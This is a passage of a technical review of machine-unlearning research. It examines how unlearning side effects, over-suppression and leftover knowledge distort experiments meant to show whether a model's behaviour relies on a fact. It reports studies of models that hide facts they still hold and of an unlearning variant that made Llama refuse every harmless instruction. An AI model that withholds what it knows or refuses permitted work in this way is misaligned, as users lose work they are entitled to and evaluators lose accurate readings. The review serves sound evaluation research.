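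A relearning test can't show by itself whether surviving information still affects the behaviour. If the birthplace comes back, the model had kept it, but may not have used it to answer the Arctic question. Deeb and Roger's definition suggests a more direct test if it is applied to the behaviour instead of the weights. A researcher could teach one copy of a model that Maren came from Tromsø and another that she came from Bergen, far south of the Arctic Circle, then unlearn the birthplace from both. If their answers to the Arctic question still differed by more than those of two ordinary training runs, the surviving information would still be affecting the behaviour, and a null reading from either copy would be uninformative about whether the behaviour relies on the birthplace. This test works only for facts that the researcher has planted.

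## Side effects on what was not targeted

For a researcher who treats a changed answer as evidence of reliance, side effects are worse than incomplete removal. Incomplete removal usually makes the measured reliance too small, whereas a side effect can make a behaviour appear to rely on a fact when it doesn't. In the earlier calculation, unlearning changed only 30% of the behaviours that relied on the fact, but a changed behaviour still had an 86% probability of relying on it because unlearning changed just 5% of the others. If unlearning changes 90% of the behaviours that rely on the fact but also half of the others, that probability is only 64%, even though this unlearning removes the fact far more thoroughly.

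### Changes that ought to happen

Some changes outside the target are correct. Suppose a model infers that the Eiffel Tower is in France from two facts, that the tower is in Paris and that Paris is in France. If unlearning removes the second fact, the model should become less certain which country the tower is in. Such spread is usually called the ripple effect, a name that *RippleBench* (Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues, 2025) traces to a 2023 benchmark for edited models. That benchmark tests whether an edit carries over to the facts it implies. For example, after an edit adds the fact that Jack Depp is Johnny Depp's son, the model should also identify him as Lily-Rose Depp's brother.

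Perfect specificity is the wrong goal, because a model that answered every other question exactly as before would still give answers derived from the fact it was supposed to lose.

Facts that were not targeted can also imply the target. A model that has unlearned that Paris is in France can infer it again if it still remembers that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris and that the tower is in France. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) proposes a method to block such inferences. It searches the model's answers and internal activations for chains of facts that lead to the target and joins them into a graph. It then computes a minimum cut, the lowest-weight set of facts whose loss breaks every chain. Unlearning these supporting facts produced deeper forgetting than unlearning the target alone.

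Removing related facts along with the target helps someone who wants the fact gone, but it changes what an experiment measures. In the Maren example, unlearning her birthplace might also remove her schooling in Tromsø. If the Arctic answer then changed, it might have relied on the schooling and not on the birthplace. Leaving the schooling alone keeps the test specific to the birthplace, but the model may then infer the birthplace from the school and give the same answer as before. Because the two designs measure reliance on different things, a researcher has to say which one they used.

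A retrained reference can help show which changes unlearning should cause. In *Unlearning's Blind Spots*, Ha, Park and Yoon (2026) used one to study over-unlearning in image classifiers, meaning the loss of retained knowledge close to the forget set. They trained a classifier on the ten classes of CIFAR-10, made it forget one class with each of nine existing methods, and tested it on pictures from the other classes. They also singled out the 2% of these test pictures that the original classifier had placed closest to the forgotten class. The table gives accuracy for some of the methods.

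| Classifier | All retained test pictures (%) | Nearest 2% (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0 | 57.8 |
| Retrained reference | 94.7 | 81.1 |
| Null-space calibration | 93.9 | 75.6 |
| Random labels | 91.4 | 61.7 |
| SalUn | 89.1 | 63.9 |
| Gradient ascent | 81.4 | 37.8 |

The reference did far better than the original on the nearest pictures. If the forgotten class was cats, a classifier without that class can no longer mistake a dog for a cat, so some of its answers about dogs should change. The random-label method, which trains the classifier to give forgotten pictures arbitrary labels, scored 19 points below the reference on the nearest pictures. A comparison with the original would miss this damage, because the method scored slightly above the original there. The four methods in the table fell short of the reference by three to seven times as much on the nearest pictures as on all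 retained pictures.

Some of the reference's advantage may not come from the missing class. Selecting pictures that the original classifier placed close to the wrong class favours pictures it got wrong, and any separately trained classifier would probably do better than the original on those. Testing a second classifier trained on all ten classes would show how much of the gain comes from this selection.

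Ha and colleagues' own measure of over-unlearning uses the original classifier as its standard. It removes the forgotten class from that classifier's predictions, rescales the rest, and compares the result with the unlearned classifier's predictions on slightly altered pictures from the forgotten class. The retrained reference scored 0.24, which counts as more over-unlearning than seven of the nine existing methods caused. Ha and colleagues accept this because they want to preserve what the original classifier had learned about the other classes. But the score is a poor guide to choosing an unlearning method for measuring reliance, because it penalises the retrained reference.

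### Facts that share parts of a model

Many ripple effects don't follow logic. Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, took the parameter update that makes a small Llama model unlearn "The capital of France is Paris" and compared it with the updates for other sentences. They used the cosine similarity

$$\cos(z,z') = \frac{\nabla L(z)^{\top}\nabla L(z')}{\|\nabla L(z)\|\,\|\nabla L(z')\|},$$

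which is 100% when both updates point the same way. When it is zero, a small step that unlearns one sentence leaves the other almost unchanged.

| Sentence | Similarity to the Paris update (%) |
|---|---|
| The capital of Spain is Madrid | 84 |
| The Paris fact in German | 54 |
| The Paris fact in Spanish | 48 |
| The Paris fact in Russian | 16 |
| The Paris fact in Portuguese | 4 |
| Salt contains sodium | 10 |
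| The library is quiet | −1 |

By this measure, unlearning the capital of France in English affects the capital of Spain more than it affects the capital of France in any of the other languages. Sondej and Yang point out that there are many ways to make "Paris" a less likely answer. The model could forget the fact, what a capital is, or that the word "is" calls for an answer. Its activations just before the answer are very similar for both capitals, so an update computed from them changes processing that the two facts share.

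The percentages compare the directions of updates and don't measure lost accuracy. A model could become less confident about Madrid and still name it correctly. The figures still suggest a useful control, which is to check whether the answer about Spain changes. The location of Paris implies nothing about Madrid, so a change in that answer is an error.

Sondej and Yang's remedy, CIR, filters such shared directions out of the update. In 50 unlearning runs, they also found that any forgetting achieved before the loss on retained text had risen by 0.1% survived later fine-tuning, while most of the forgetting achieved after that point did not. They found this threshold by trial and error, so it may differ for other models.

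Personal data show a similar pattern. *PrivUn* (2026) reports that unlearning some people's details also affected associated details, but the spread did not follow explicit relationships such as social networks. As the forget set grew from 5% to 100% of the available data, the share of details that attackers could recover changed in nearly the same way for the forgotten and the associated data. In one attack on data from the energy company Enron, unlearning 5% brought recovery below 1% for both, while in another, recovery stayed high for both.

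How connected a fact is to the rest of a model's knowledge, called its entanglement, also affects how well unlearning works on the fact itself. *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers* (2025) found that entanglement predicts whether a fact leaks after unlearning, with more entangled facts leaking more under some algorithms and less under others. If a researcher gets different readings for a famous fact and an obscure one, the difference may therefore come from how the algorithm treats well-connected facts, even if the behaviours rely equally on both.

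### Damage to neighbouring knowledge

Rinberg and colleagues measured how far damage spreads through a subject. They took 584 topics from the WMDP questions on dangerous biology, ranked Wikipedia articles by their similarity to each topic, and had a language model write multiple-choice questions about the articles, almost 353,000 in all. If $U(\theta,c')$ is the accuracy of model $\theta$ on topic $c'$, the ripple effect at distance $x$ from the target topic $c$ is the average loss

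$$R_c(x) = \mathbb{E}_{c':\,d(c,c')=x}\big[U(\theta,c') - U(\theta',c')\big],$$

where $\theta'$ is the unlearned model and $d$ the distance between topics.

In tests on Llama-3-8B, all eight unlearning methods caused the largest accuracy losses close to the target, and with most of them accuracy recovered further away. Gradient difference and TAR, a method designed to resist tampering, caused steep losses at every distance. Earlier evaluations of the same methods on MMLU had found only minimal losses.

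Rinberg and colleagues conclude that the pattern of damage depends on the unlearning method and hardly at all on the model. The evidence is good for ELM, which trains a model to imitate one that lacks knowledge of the subject, because they tested it on four model families. It is weaker for RMU, which they tested on only two.

The benchmark measures similarity between topics, so it can't separate logical consequences from errors. Some close neighbours, such as the article on weaponising anthrax, cover knowledge that WMDP unlearning is supposed to remove. Another problem is that the correct option is B or C for 82% of the questions. Rinberg and colleagues argue that this doesn't affect comparisons because both models answer the same questions. That is true only if unlearning doesn't change the model's preference for particular letters. A model that knew nothing would score 44% by always choosing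 C and 10% by always choosing A.

Multiple-choice questions can also miss a model's failure to write a sensible answer, so Ko, Just and colleagues (2025) used open questions in *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*. They took keywords from the harmful texts in the forget set and had a language model write harmless questions about them. For instance, a text on mixing chemicals for a bomb might lead to a question about mixing ingredients in cooking. They removed questions that the forget set could help answer. Another language model scored the answers from 1 to 10 and gave unlearned models the lowest score in 75.2% of these cases, although the original model could answer the questions. Answers with that score were typically incomplete or gibberish.

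To search more widely, Ko and colleagues trained a language model to write valid questions that the unlearned model would answer badly, and kept the most successful ones. Up to 98.7% of the answers to these questions received the lowest score. Severe failures therefore existed in models that had kept their scores on standard benchmarks, but the figure doesn't estimate how much knowledge was lost, because the researchers had selected the questions for failure. Training the models on the failed questions repaired some of the damage, but new failures appeared elsewhere.

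*Exploring and Bridging Knowledge Holes in Unlearned Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar benchmark for models that handle images and text. The benchmark separates wording from subject by taking phrases and answer formats from the forget set, such as "fill A with B" or a list of steps, and using them in tasks on harmless topics. Controls like these would be useful in reliance experiments, because Yoon and colleagues found that unlearning can suppress an answer's template more than the fact in it.

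### New behaviours and detectable traces

Unlearning can also give a model behaviours it didn't have before. RMU moves the activations for forget text towards a random direction. In *Beyond forgetting*, Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested a direction that has a meaning. They trained a linear probe to distinguish harmful from harmless instructions using the original model's activations, and took the probe's weights as a direction $v$ associated with refusal. They then trained the model much as RMU does, but moved the activations for forget text towards $h_{ref}(x) + c\,v$, the original activations plus a step in the refusal direction.

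The forget set covered hazardous biology and cybersecurity, and the retain set was text from Wikipedia. The table shows how often Llama-3-8B refused harmless instructions after unlearning, with refusals identified by stock phrases such as "As an AI language model".

| Version of the model | Harmless instructions refused (%) | MMLU (%) | Hazardous knowledge (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.8 | 63.8 | 58.7 |
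| Random direction | 4.8 | 62.7 | 34.0 |
| Refusal direction | 100.0 | 62.5 | 31.8 |

The last two versions have almost the same MMLU score, but one of them refuses every harmless instruction in the test. The retain term may have failed to prevent this because user instructions differ from encyclopedia text. If a researcher had used ordinary instructions to test a behaviour in that version, every answer would have been a refusal, and the behaviour would have appeared to rely on knowledge of dangerous biology.

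Dang and colleagues chose that direction on purpose, and they also prove that a random direction is unlikely to match any given concept. With 4,096 activations per layer, the cosine between the two has at most about a 1.2% chance of exceeding 0.05 in absolute value. Random directions still had effects. When Zephyr-7B was given only a country's name and a blank label, its accuracy at naming the capital fell from 24.6% to 11.2%. Mistral-7B, asked whether positive film reviews were positive or negative, gave neither answer 93.2% of the time after one random-direction run, compared with 0% before. After another random-direction run, evaluated on negative reviews, the figure was 0.5%. A change after a single run is therefore weak evidence that the loss of the target caused it.

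Effects like these leave traces in outputs that have nothing to do with the forget set. Suppose someone sends one harmless instruction to a Llama model that is equally likely to be the original or the refusal-direction version. Guessing that the model is the unlearned version if it refuses, and the original if it doesn't, would be right about 98% of the time. With the random-direction version, the same rule would be right only 50.5% of the time, so finding a trace depends on checking the right behaviour. Dang and colleagues cite *Unlearning isn't invisible*, a 2026 paper by Chen, Pal and colleagues on detecting traces of unlearning in model outputs. A trace in unrelated answers is evidence that unlearning changed more than its target, but the change may not have affected the behaviour under test.

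### Proxies, cancellation and subgroups

The way researchers test and average results can also hide changes. In *CAFÉ*, Mazhar and Galhotra (2026) studied this with models that predict an outcome from a list of features. In their example, a lender must stop using an applicant's precise location to predict defaults. The updated model no longer uses the location, but it still uses the commuting distance, which depends on the location, so the prediction still changes when an applicant moves house.

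CAFÉ takes a real case, sets the forbidden feature to each of two values $a$ and $b$, and recomputes every feature that depends on it. If $x_a$ and $x_b$ are the resulting inputs, the remaining influence on model $M'$ is

$$I(M') = \mathbb{E}_x\big|M'(x_b) - M'(x_a)\big|.$$

A direct test changes only the forbidden feature and holds the rest fixed. Mazhar and Galhotra retrained models without the forbidden feature on data from two standard causal networks, Insurance and ALARM. Direct tests detected no remaining influence, but 84% of the original influence remained through dependent features in one network and 93% in the other. With US census data, they estimated that 94% of the influence of a person's sex remained, because another column recorded whether the person was a husband or a wife. That estimate depends on an assumed causal order of the variables.

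CAFÉ's standard is stricter than matching a retrained reference, since a model retrained without the feature can fail it. The feature can still influence the model's output through information the model is still given. Similarly, a language model can infer a forgotten birthplace from a school named in the prompt and give the same answer as before, even if unlearning removed the birthplace completely.

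Opposite effects can also cancel. In *Towards Reliable Testing of Machine Unlearning*, Mazhar and Galhotra (2026) ran a simulation with known true effects, in which a feature acted on the prediction through two routes, with effects of +0.53 and −0.50 after retraining. The overall influence was small, so a test with some tolerance could pass a model that still depended heavily on the feature. They describe a similar case in data on drug use, where education lowered the predicted risk through health awareness and conscientiousness but raised it through social exposure and extraversion. Standard tests rated education's influence as weak.

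In an unlearning experiment, a side effect can cancel the effect of real reliance in the same way. If unlearning Maren's birthplace lowered the Arctic answer by 0.30 while a new tendency to answer "yes" raised it by 0.28, the measured drop would be only 0.02.

Averages over cases can hide effects in small groups. In another CAFÉ simulation, the remaining influence was 0.076 across the whole population but 0.39 in a group making up a tenth of it. One unlearning method reduced the influence by 30% overall and also reduced it in the most affected group, but raised it from 0.07 to 0.28 in a different group. Mazhar and Galhotra worked with tables and images and left the extension to text open, but the averaging problem is the same for language models. An average reading of 0.05 over 100 botanists could mean slight reliance for all of them, or readings of 0.50 for ten and zero for the rest.

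### Why general scores miss the damage

Unlearning can badly damage a model's knowledge of one topic while barely changing its total score on a broad benchmark. If the topic supplies 1% of the questions and accuracy on it falls from 75% to the 25% expected from guessing, the total score falls by half a percentage point. Gains on other topics could easily hide a loss that small.

A small held-out sample may contain no damaged questions at all. If unlearning changes the answers to a share $p$ of all questions, a random sample of $n$ questions misses every change with probability

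$$(1-p)^n.$$

FUR checks specificity with 20 questions. A check of that size has a 36% chance of missing the side effects entirely when unlearning changes 5% of answers, and an 82% chance when it changes 1%. With 200 questions, the check would still miss a 1% change 13% of the time. Averaging over many unlearning runs gives a better estimate of typical damage but reveals little about the one answer under test.

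Randomly sampled questions are also mostly distant from the unlearned fact, whereas a researcher usually suspects that a behaviour relies on a fact because the two are related. Rinberg and colleagues found the largest losses in related knowledge, so the rate of accidental change on distant questions probably underestimates the rate for the behaviour under test.

Controls close to the target are more informative but also more likely to change for legitimate reasons. After a model loses Maren's birthplace, it should become less certain which country she was born in, unless it learned her nationality separately. It should still give the correct birthplace for another botanist and the correct latitude for Tromsø. The researcher needs to decide which controls should change before running the experiment, because it is easy to explain an unexpected change afterwards as a consequence of losing the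 fact.

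## Tests on models whose contents are known

Control questions can reveal side effects, but a researcher must also check whether the model still holds the fact. Tests for this, such as reworded questions, probes and relearning, can give wrong results. To find out when they do, researchers have tried them on models whose contents they already knew.

### Taught and never-taught models

In *OpenUnlearning*, Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) trained 30 versions of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on material that included the facts in 400 TOFU questions, and another 30 on similar material without them. Some versions were trained on the facts as biographies and others on the facts as questions. They rated 12 metrics by the probability that a model trained on the facts scores higher than one that wasn't, where 0.5 is chance. TOFU's truth ratio scored highest, at 0.95. ROUGE, which counts the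 words an answer shares with the correct one, reached only 0.79, partly because an answer can repeat most of the correct sentence and still get the fact wrong. Lee and colleagues later used this test to validate their Unlearning Depth Score.

A metric that works on one set of models may do worse on another. *Open-MMUnlearning* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with a model that handles images as well as text. The truth ratio's score fell to 0.81, below the 0.87 of a version of ROUGE. A statistical test that compares a model's truth ratios with those of the retrained reference scored highest, at 0.99.

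Neither study included models that were taught a fact but withhold it. A metric that only detects whether a model states the facts could separate taught from never-taught models perfectly in these studies, but it would classify every model that withholds them as never taught.

### Adding models that hide the facts

Kaleem (2026), in *Compared to What?*, filled this gap in November 2026. Kaleem invented 156 people and assigned each a birthplace from a list of 12 cities, such as Paris and Tokyo. The forget set contained 48 of the people and the retain set 60. The other 48 were controls whose birthplaces no model ever learned. Using two small language models, GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters) and Qwen3-0.6B (596 million), Kaleem built three kinds of reference model, or anchor:

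- The present anchor learned the birthplaces of everyone in the forget and retain sets.
- The absent anchor had the same training without the forget set. It named the right city for 2 to 6% of the forgotten people, and guessing among 12 cities would give about 8%.
- The suppressed anchor began as a copy of the present anchor and then unlearned the forget set with NPO, but only its upper layers could change.

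In some runs Kaleem froze every layer but the last, and in others about the lower three quarters of the layers. The frozen layers have the same activations as those layers in the present anchor for every input, so whatever they encoded about the birthplaces is still in the model, even when the model no longer states the birthplaces.

To compare models at a similar level of damage, Kaleem took the earliest checkpoint in each run that met three conditions: accuracy of at most 15% on the forget set, at least 80% of the original accuracy on the retain set, and perplexity on ordinary sentences at most 1.2 times the original. The suppressed anchors met them easily. Gradient difference met them on neither model, and RMU met them only on Qwen3, right at the limit. NPO met them in two of three runs on GPT-2. On Qwen3, Kaleem raised the perplexity limit for NPO to 1.35 times the original after the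 first attempt failed.

Each diagnostic gives every forgotten person a score. Kaleem reports the probability that a randomly chosen person scores higher in the model under test than in the absent anchor, so 0.5 means the diagnostic does not distinguish the two models. For the suppressed anchors, this probability was 0.52 to 0.55 for answer accuracy and 0.51 to 0.58 for accuracy on reworded questions. A researcher who only asked questions would have concluded that these models had lost the facts.

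The internal diagnostics did better. The table shows their results for the suppressed anchors and for the ordinary unlearned models. In the relearning test, Kaleem trained each model on half of the forgotten people, tested it on the other half, and compared the improvement with that from the same training on people the model had never been taught about.

| Diagnostic | Suppressed anchors | NPO, GPT-2 | NPO, Qwen3 | RMU, Qwen3 |
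|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, last layer | 0.81–0.89 | 0.52–0.61 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.50 |
| Logit lens, middle layers | 0.88–1.00 | 0.51–0.55 | 0.32–0.42 | 0.76 |
| Relearning | 0.65–0.80 | 0.61–0.69 | 0.58–0.61 | 0.82 |

All three methods detected the hidden facts, although relearning separated the models less clearly than the other two. When the absent anchor was retrained with other random seeds, its probe and logit-lens results stayed within 0.06 of 0.5, so chance differences between training runs cannot explain the first two values in the suppressed column.

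Kaleem also tested a rule that classes a change as specific to the forget set if activations on forget questions move at least 1.5 times as far as those on control questions. The rule failed on known cases. On GPT-2 it rejected an edit that provably removes everything a linear probe could read about the cities, and on Qwen3 it accepted a suppressed anchor whose lower 27 layers had not changed. The distance activations move is evidence of change, but not of what information the change removed.

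### Conflicting results for NPO

The diagnostics that had all detected the hidden facts gave conflicting results for ordinary unlearning. NPO matters most here because FUR, the test of stated reasoning, uses it. A probe on the NPO versions of Qwen3 identified the right city for 11 to 17% of the forgotten people, close to the 10% for the absent anchor. The facts were gone by this measure, but not by relearning. On a scale where the absent anchor scores 0 and the present anchor 1, the NPO models scored between 0.01 and 0.11 with a probe three quarters of the way up the network, and between 0.70 and 0.84 on relearning.

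The conflict is less clear in the table, where the last-layer probe and the relearning test put NPO on Qwen3 about equally far from 0.5. It appears when each diagnostic is scaled by how much it moves for a model known to hold the facts, because relearning moves little even for that model. Kaleem acknowledges that this makes the rescaled relearning figure unstable, and that the relearning test used only one absent anchor. With 48 people, a value near 0.6 also has a standard error of about 0.06, so no single Qwen3 run is convincing. All five NPO runs leaned the same way, which is better evidence, though they share reference models. The conflict is clearest for RMU, which scored 0.50 on the probe and 0.82 on relearning.

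Relearning results can also depend on how researchers allow for different starting points. *DecisionUnlearn-Bench* (Wu and Lim, 2026) tested models that sort customers' requests into categories after they had unlearned some of those categories. An unlearned 9-billion-parameter Qwen model began relearning with a probability of 0.61 for the right category, compared with 0.48 for a reference model retrained without the unlearned categories. Its average probability during relearning was higher than the reference's, its gain from the starting point was smaller, and its gain as a share of the room left for improvement was larger. It therefore relearned faster or more slowly than the reference, depending on the measure.

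A probe that performs at chance doesn't establish that NPO has removed a fact. In the relearning test, training the model on data about some people improved its answers about others, so it may still have held information about the others in a form the probe could not detect.

### Less likely than if the model had never learned it

In Kaleem's study, the probability of the correct city was enough to distinguish every unlearned model from the absent anchor. The correct city's average log probability was −9 nats for the absent GPT-2 anchor, and −33 and −36 nats for the two NPO runs.

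Some of this drop came from general damage, because NPO also lowered the probability of the correct city for the control people. The table shows the two parts of the drop separately, measured in nats below the absent anchor.

| Model | Drop for never-taught people | Further drop for forgotten people | Total drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, NPO | 16–17 | 8–10 | 24–27 |
| Qwen3, NPO | 10–15 | 13–32 | 23–46 |
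| Qwen3, RMU | 1 | 7 | 8 |
| GPT-2, suppressed anchors | 10–14 | 9–23 | 19–37 |
| Qwen3, suppressed anchors | 13–21 | 39–44 | 58–61 |

On GPT-2, about two thirds of NPO's effect fell on the control people, whom the model had never learned about. Both runs had passed the checks on retained facts and perplexity, so this side effect would have gone unnoticed without the controls.

NPO's formula helps explain the overshoot. Kaleem set $\beta$ to 0.1, as Tutek and colleagues did for FUR. The present anchor gave the right city a probability close to 1, so by the time the answer has fallen to the never-taught level of −9 nats, the weight on the example is

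$$W = \frac{2e^{-0.9}}{e^{-0.9}+1} \approx 0.58.$$

The method still pushes the answer down at more than half its original strength when it passes the point where it should stop. At −33 nats, 7% of that strength remains. With $\beta = 1$, the weight at −9 nats would be about 0.0002.

These averages don't show whether NPO lowered the score of the true city in particular or of every city for the forgotten people. The probe results favour the second explanation. A model computes its output scores almost linearly from its last layer, so if the true city alone had an extremely low score, a linear probe on that layer should have been able to identify it. In either case, the model responds differently to the forgotten people than to strangers.

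A model in this state is a poor substitute for one that lacks the fact. Suppose that without Ilse Maren's birthplace a model would guess from her name, giving a probability of 0.10 to Tromsø, 0.50 to other towns north of the Arctic Circle and 0.40 to southern ones. Its probability that she was born north of the Circle would then be 0.60. If unlearning rules out Tromsø and leaves the other guesses in proportion, that probability becomes 0.50/0.90, or 0.56, and the measured reliance, which is the drop from the original 0.90, is 0.34 instead of 0.30. The error is small because most of the northern probability was on other towns. If Tromsø had the whole 0.60, ruling it out would reduce the probability of a northern birthplace to zero, and the measured reliance would be 0.90, three times the true figure. In general, over-suppression exaggerates reliance more when there are fewer alternatives,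 and multiple-choice questions offer very few.

Other studies have found the same overshoot. *FaLW* (2026) reports that SalUn, one of the methods in the earlier comparison of image classifiers, makes forgotten data consistently less probable than retraining does, even though SalUn trains on a retain set. In Dorna and colleagues' comparison, gradient difference scored 0.97 on a scale of forgetting, while the retrained reference scored 0.31.

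Wu and Lim measured how the rest of a model's answers change when unlearning overshoots, meaning that it takes more probability away from the forgotten categories than retraining does. They scored how far the whole distribution of answers had moved towards the retrained model's, from 0 for the original model to 1 for a perfect match. Three unlearned versions removed 1.18, 1.61 and 1.93 times as much probability as retraining and scored 0.17, −0.17 and −0.39, so the two that overshot most were further from the retrained model than the original was. Removing about the right amount did not guarantee a good match either. On another dataset, gradient ascent and RMU removed 0.68 and 0.72 times as much probability as retraining but scored 0.55 and 0.04, so RMU must have moved the probability to the wrong places.

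FUR probably stops well short of this overshoot. Its highest average efficacy, 72%, corresponds to a fall of about 1.3 nats in the log-probability of a whole sentence. It is more likely to leave information behind. But a researcher who strengthened the unlearning until the model stopped stating the fact could overshoot, as happened with Kaleem's models. Overshooting could also produce the rise in changed answers that Tutek and colleagues took as a sign of faithful chains.

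### Comparing unlearned models with retraining

Yang and Yeung argue that unlearning should aim to restore the behaviour of the retrained model, not make the forgotten answers as unlikely as possible. They tested this standard on nine open models with 360 million to 1.7 billion parameters. Each model learned four invented facts to forget and four to retain, with five random seeds per model, making 45 cases. Because some facts must be retained, a method cannot succeed by restoring the model from before this training, which lacks both sets of facts. Yang and Yeung then produced 820 unlearned models with several methods and many settings.

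Models that closely matched the retrained reference on the wordings used in training still gave the forgotten facts too much probability under other wordings, by an average of 2.82 nats, or a factor of 17. Methods that train on particular wordings, including gradient ascent and NPO, mostly lowered the facts' probability only under those wordings. Methods that edit the weights more directly, such as by subtracting the change caused by learning the facts, also lowered it under other wordings, but they damaged the model's knowledge of facts it was meant to keep.

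These models gave the facts too high a probability, so the 2.82-nat gap is the opposite of over-suppression, although Kaleem cites it as the same effect. Yang and Yeung's finding that gradient ascent and NPO overshoot the retrained model does agree with Kaleem's. The same method can therefore leave a fact too probable or make it too improbable, depending on the settings and the wording.

Retraining is a noisy standard. Yang and Yeung found a median difference of 0.93 nats between repeated retrainings across five model families, with a range of 0.82 to 2.92 nats. In the noisiest family, two equally good references could give a fact probabilities that differ by a factor of 18.

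*On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning* (2025) found that results typically varied more between starting models trained with different random seeds than between repeated unlearning runs or repeated retraining. A researcher who repeats unlearning on only one starting model will therefore tend to underestimate the uncertainty. Yu and colleagues proved that a common class of unlearning methods cannot guarantee a match with retraining. When they repeated some of their experiments with four seeds, the spread in results widened steadily as unlearning went on.

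Yang and Yeung planned to approve a model if it passed a test for leftover knowledge, kept its average loss on the retained facts below 0.5 nats, and returned close to the original model after relearning the forgotten facts. Only 3 of the 820 unlearned models qualified, but the retrained reference qualified in only 1 of 45 cases, so the low pass rate was not evidence that the unlearning methods had failed. Even the original model met the limit on retained facts in only 4 cases, because the models had never learned those facts well enough.

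### Testing without a retrained reference

The test for leftover knowledge held up much better, and it doesn't need a retrained model. It compares the forgotten facts with similar invented facts that no model ever learned. For each forgotten fact $F_i$ and each never-learned fact $P_j$, it measures how much the loss differs between the unlearned model $C$ and the base model $M_0$, which learned neither:

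$$\Delta^F_i = L_C(F_i)-L_{M_0}(F_i), \qquad \Delta^P_j = L_C(P_j)-L_{M_0}(P_j).$$

General damage should raise both differences, while leftover knowledge lowers only $\Delta^F$. The test ranks all the differences and rejects the model if those for the forgotten facts are significantly lower.

The number of never-learned facts limits what the test can detect. With four forgotten and four never-learned facts, there are 70 ways to divide the ranks between the two groups, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/70. When the researchers correct for testing 20 models at once, that is too high to reject any model, however much it remembers. With 16 never-learned facts there are 4,845 ways, and the test rejected 498 of the 820 unlearned models. Adding such facts takes little work, because the researcher only has to run the models on them.

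Yang and Yeung then tried the test on models whose contents they knew. One was a router that sent any question naming a forgotten subject to the base model and every other question to the original model. Another was the original model with a fixed penalty of 10 on the score of each token in the forgotten answers.

| Model | Holds the facts? | Cases in which the test accepted it |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained reference | No | 44 of 45 |
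| Original model | Yes | 0 of 45 |
| Router | Yes | 10 of 45 |
| Penalty on the forgotten answers | Yes | 28 of 45 |

The test is good at detecting models whose answers still reveal the forgotten facts, but it wasn't designed to detect answers that are too unlikely. Adding the other output tests and a check that the forgotten facts were about as probable as in the reference reduced the last figure to 12. In those 12 cases, the penalty happened to bring the answers to about the same probability as in the reference. Passing the leftover-knowledge test is also weak evidence that an unlearned model matches one that was never taught the facts. Only 28% of the 322 unlearned models that passed were statistically equivalent to a never-taught model, within the noise of retraining.

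Yang and Yeung also proved when a rule can choose between unlearned models without the retrained model as a reference. Let $\tau^*$ be the loss that the retrained model would have on the forgotten facts. Under their assumptions, a rule that isn't given the retrained model can always pick an adequate unlearned model if and only if $\tau^*$ can be calculated from the information the rule is given. The "only if" part holds because, if two situations give the rule the same information but have different values of $\tau^*$, the rule must make the same choice in both. The assumptions ensure that no unlearned model is adequate in both, so the choice must be inadequate in at least one. Yang and Yeung acknowledge that the assumptions are strong.

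Never-learned facts of the same kind reveal $\tau^*$ for an invented fact that nothing else implies, but not for a fact that a model can infer. In TOFU, the fictional authors' birthplaces, parents and book titles tend to fit together. A model retrained without some of these facts had a loss of only about 0.5 to 2 nats on the missing answers, compared with about 8 nats on questions about other never-learned facts. With those other questions as the reference, every unlearned model appeared to retain too much, and the test rejected them all.

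Yang and Yeung suggest checking for this in advance by giving the base model the related evidence in its prompt. If a base model rates Tromsø as a likely birthplace for Maren when the prompt says she went to school there, a retrained model whose training data still included the school would probably do the same. In models where the researchers controlled how far other facts implied the answer, the estimate had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the true gap between the original and retrained models.

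A model can also answer correctly by using clues in the question. Wu and Lim removed every training example of certain categories of banking request, but their retrained models still sorted 21 to 32% of the removed examples correctly, because they could match the requests to the categories' names and descriptions. Accuracy fell to zero when meaningless codes replaced the names and descriptions. One retrained model's accuracy rose from 27% to 80% when the options were cut from 77 to 12, keeping the deleted categories and a random selection of others. A correct answer after unlearning therefore does not always mean that the unlearning failed, and whether it does depends partly on the options the researcher offers.

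### Facts left in a reasoning trace

After unlearning, a model that writes out its reasoning before answering may leave a forgotten fact out of its answer but still write it in its reasoning. In *Auditing Reasoning-Trace Memorization Claims after Unlearning with Head-Conditioned Canaries* (May 2026), Li, Fan and Zhuang tested whether this means that the weights still hold the fact and the answer hides it.

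Researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model based on Qwen on the biographies of 60 invented authors, each with a distinctive phrase, or canary. The model learned to restate an author's biography in its reasoning before answering. The researchers then used negative preference optimization (NPO) to unlearn the authors, but applied it only to the final answers. To test the result, they prompted the model with the first six words of each canary and used a program to check whether the complete phrase appeared in the reasoning and in the answer. After 1,600 steps, it appeared in 83% of the reasoning texts and 60% of the answers. In 12 of the 14 cases where only the reasoning contained the phrase, the answer repeated the opening words and stopped.

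Li and colleagues then kept the weights fixed and replaced the model's reasoning with a short sentence that did not contain the phrase. This should have made no difference if the answers depended only on what the weights held. Instead, the share of answers with the phrase fell from 60% to 37%, and to 20% with no reasoning. When they repeated the whole experiment with another random seed, the gap was similar, at 18 points, but the same replacement raised the share from 68% to 100%. The answers therefore depended heavily on the text that preceded them, but the direction of the effect differed between the two training runs.

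The scoring program could also create or reverse the gap. In a model based on Llama, unlearning had no effect on the answers, but the marker that ends the reasoning was missing from at least 60% of the outputs. The program counted those outputs entirely as answers, which produced a gap of −92 points, whereas counting them as reasoning would have produced a gap of +92.

Li and colleagues conclude that a gap neither proves nor rules out memory in the weights. Another of their measurements suggests that memory remained. When they gave the first unlearned model the opening of a canary and then each correct word in turn, it still ranked the correct next token first at least 90% of the time. They do not count this as evidence of memory, because they did not test mismatched openings for comparison. Still, a model that had never seen these invented phrases would probably not do so well.

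A control based on the replacement test would be useful in experiments on reliance. When an unlearned model writes different reasoning and then gives a different answer, the new reasoning text may have caused the new answer. Giving the original and unlearned models the same reasoning text would separate the effect of the text from the effect of the changed weights.

### From detecting facts to measuring reliance

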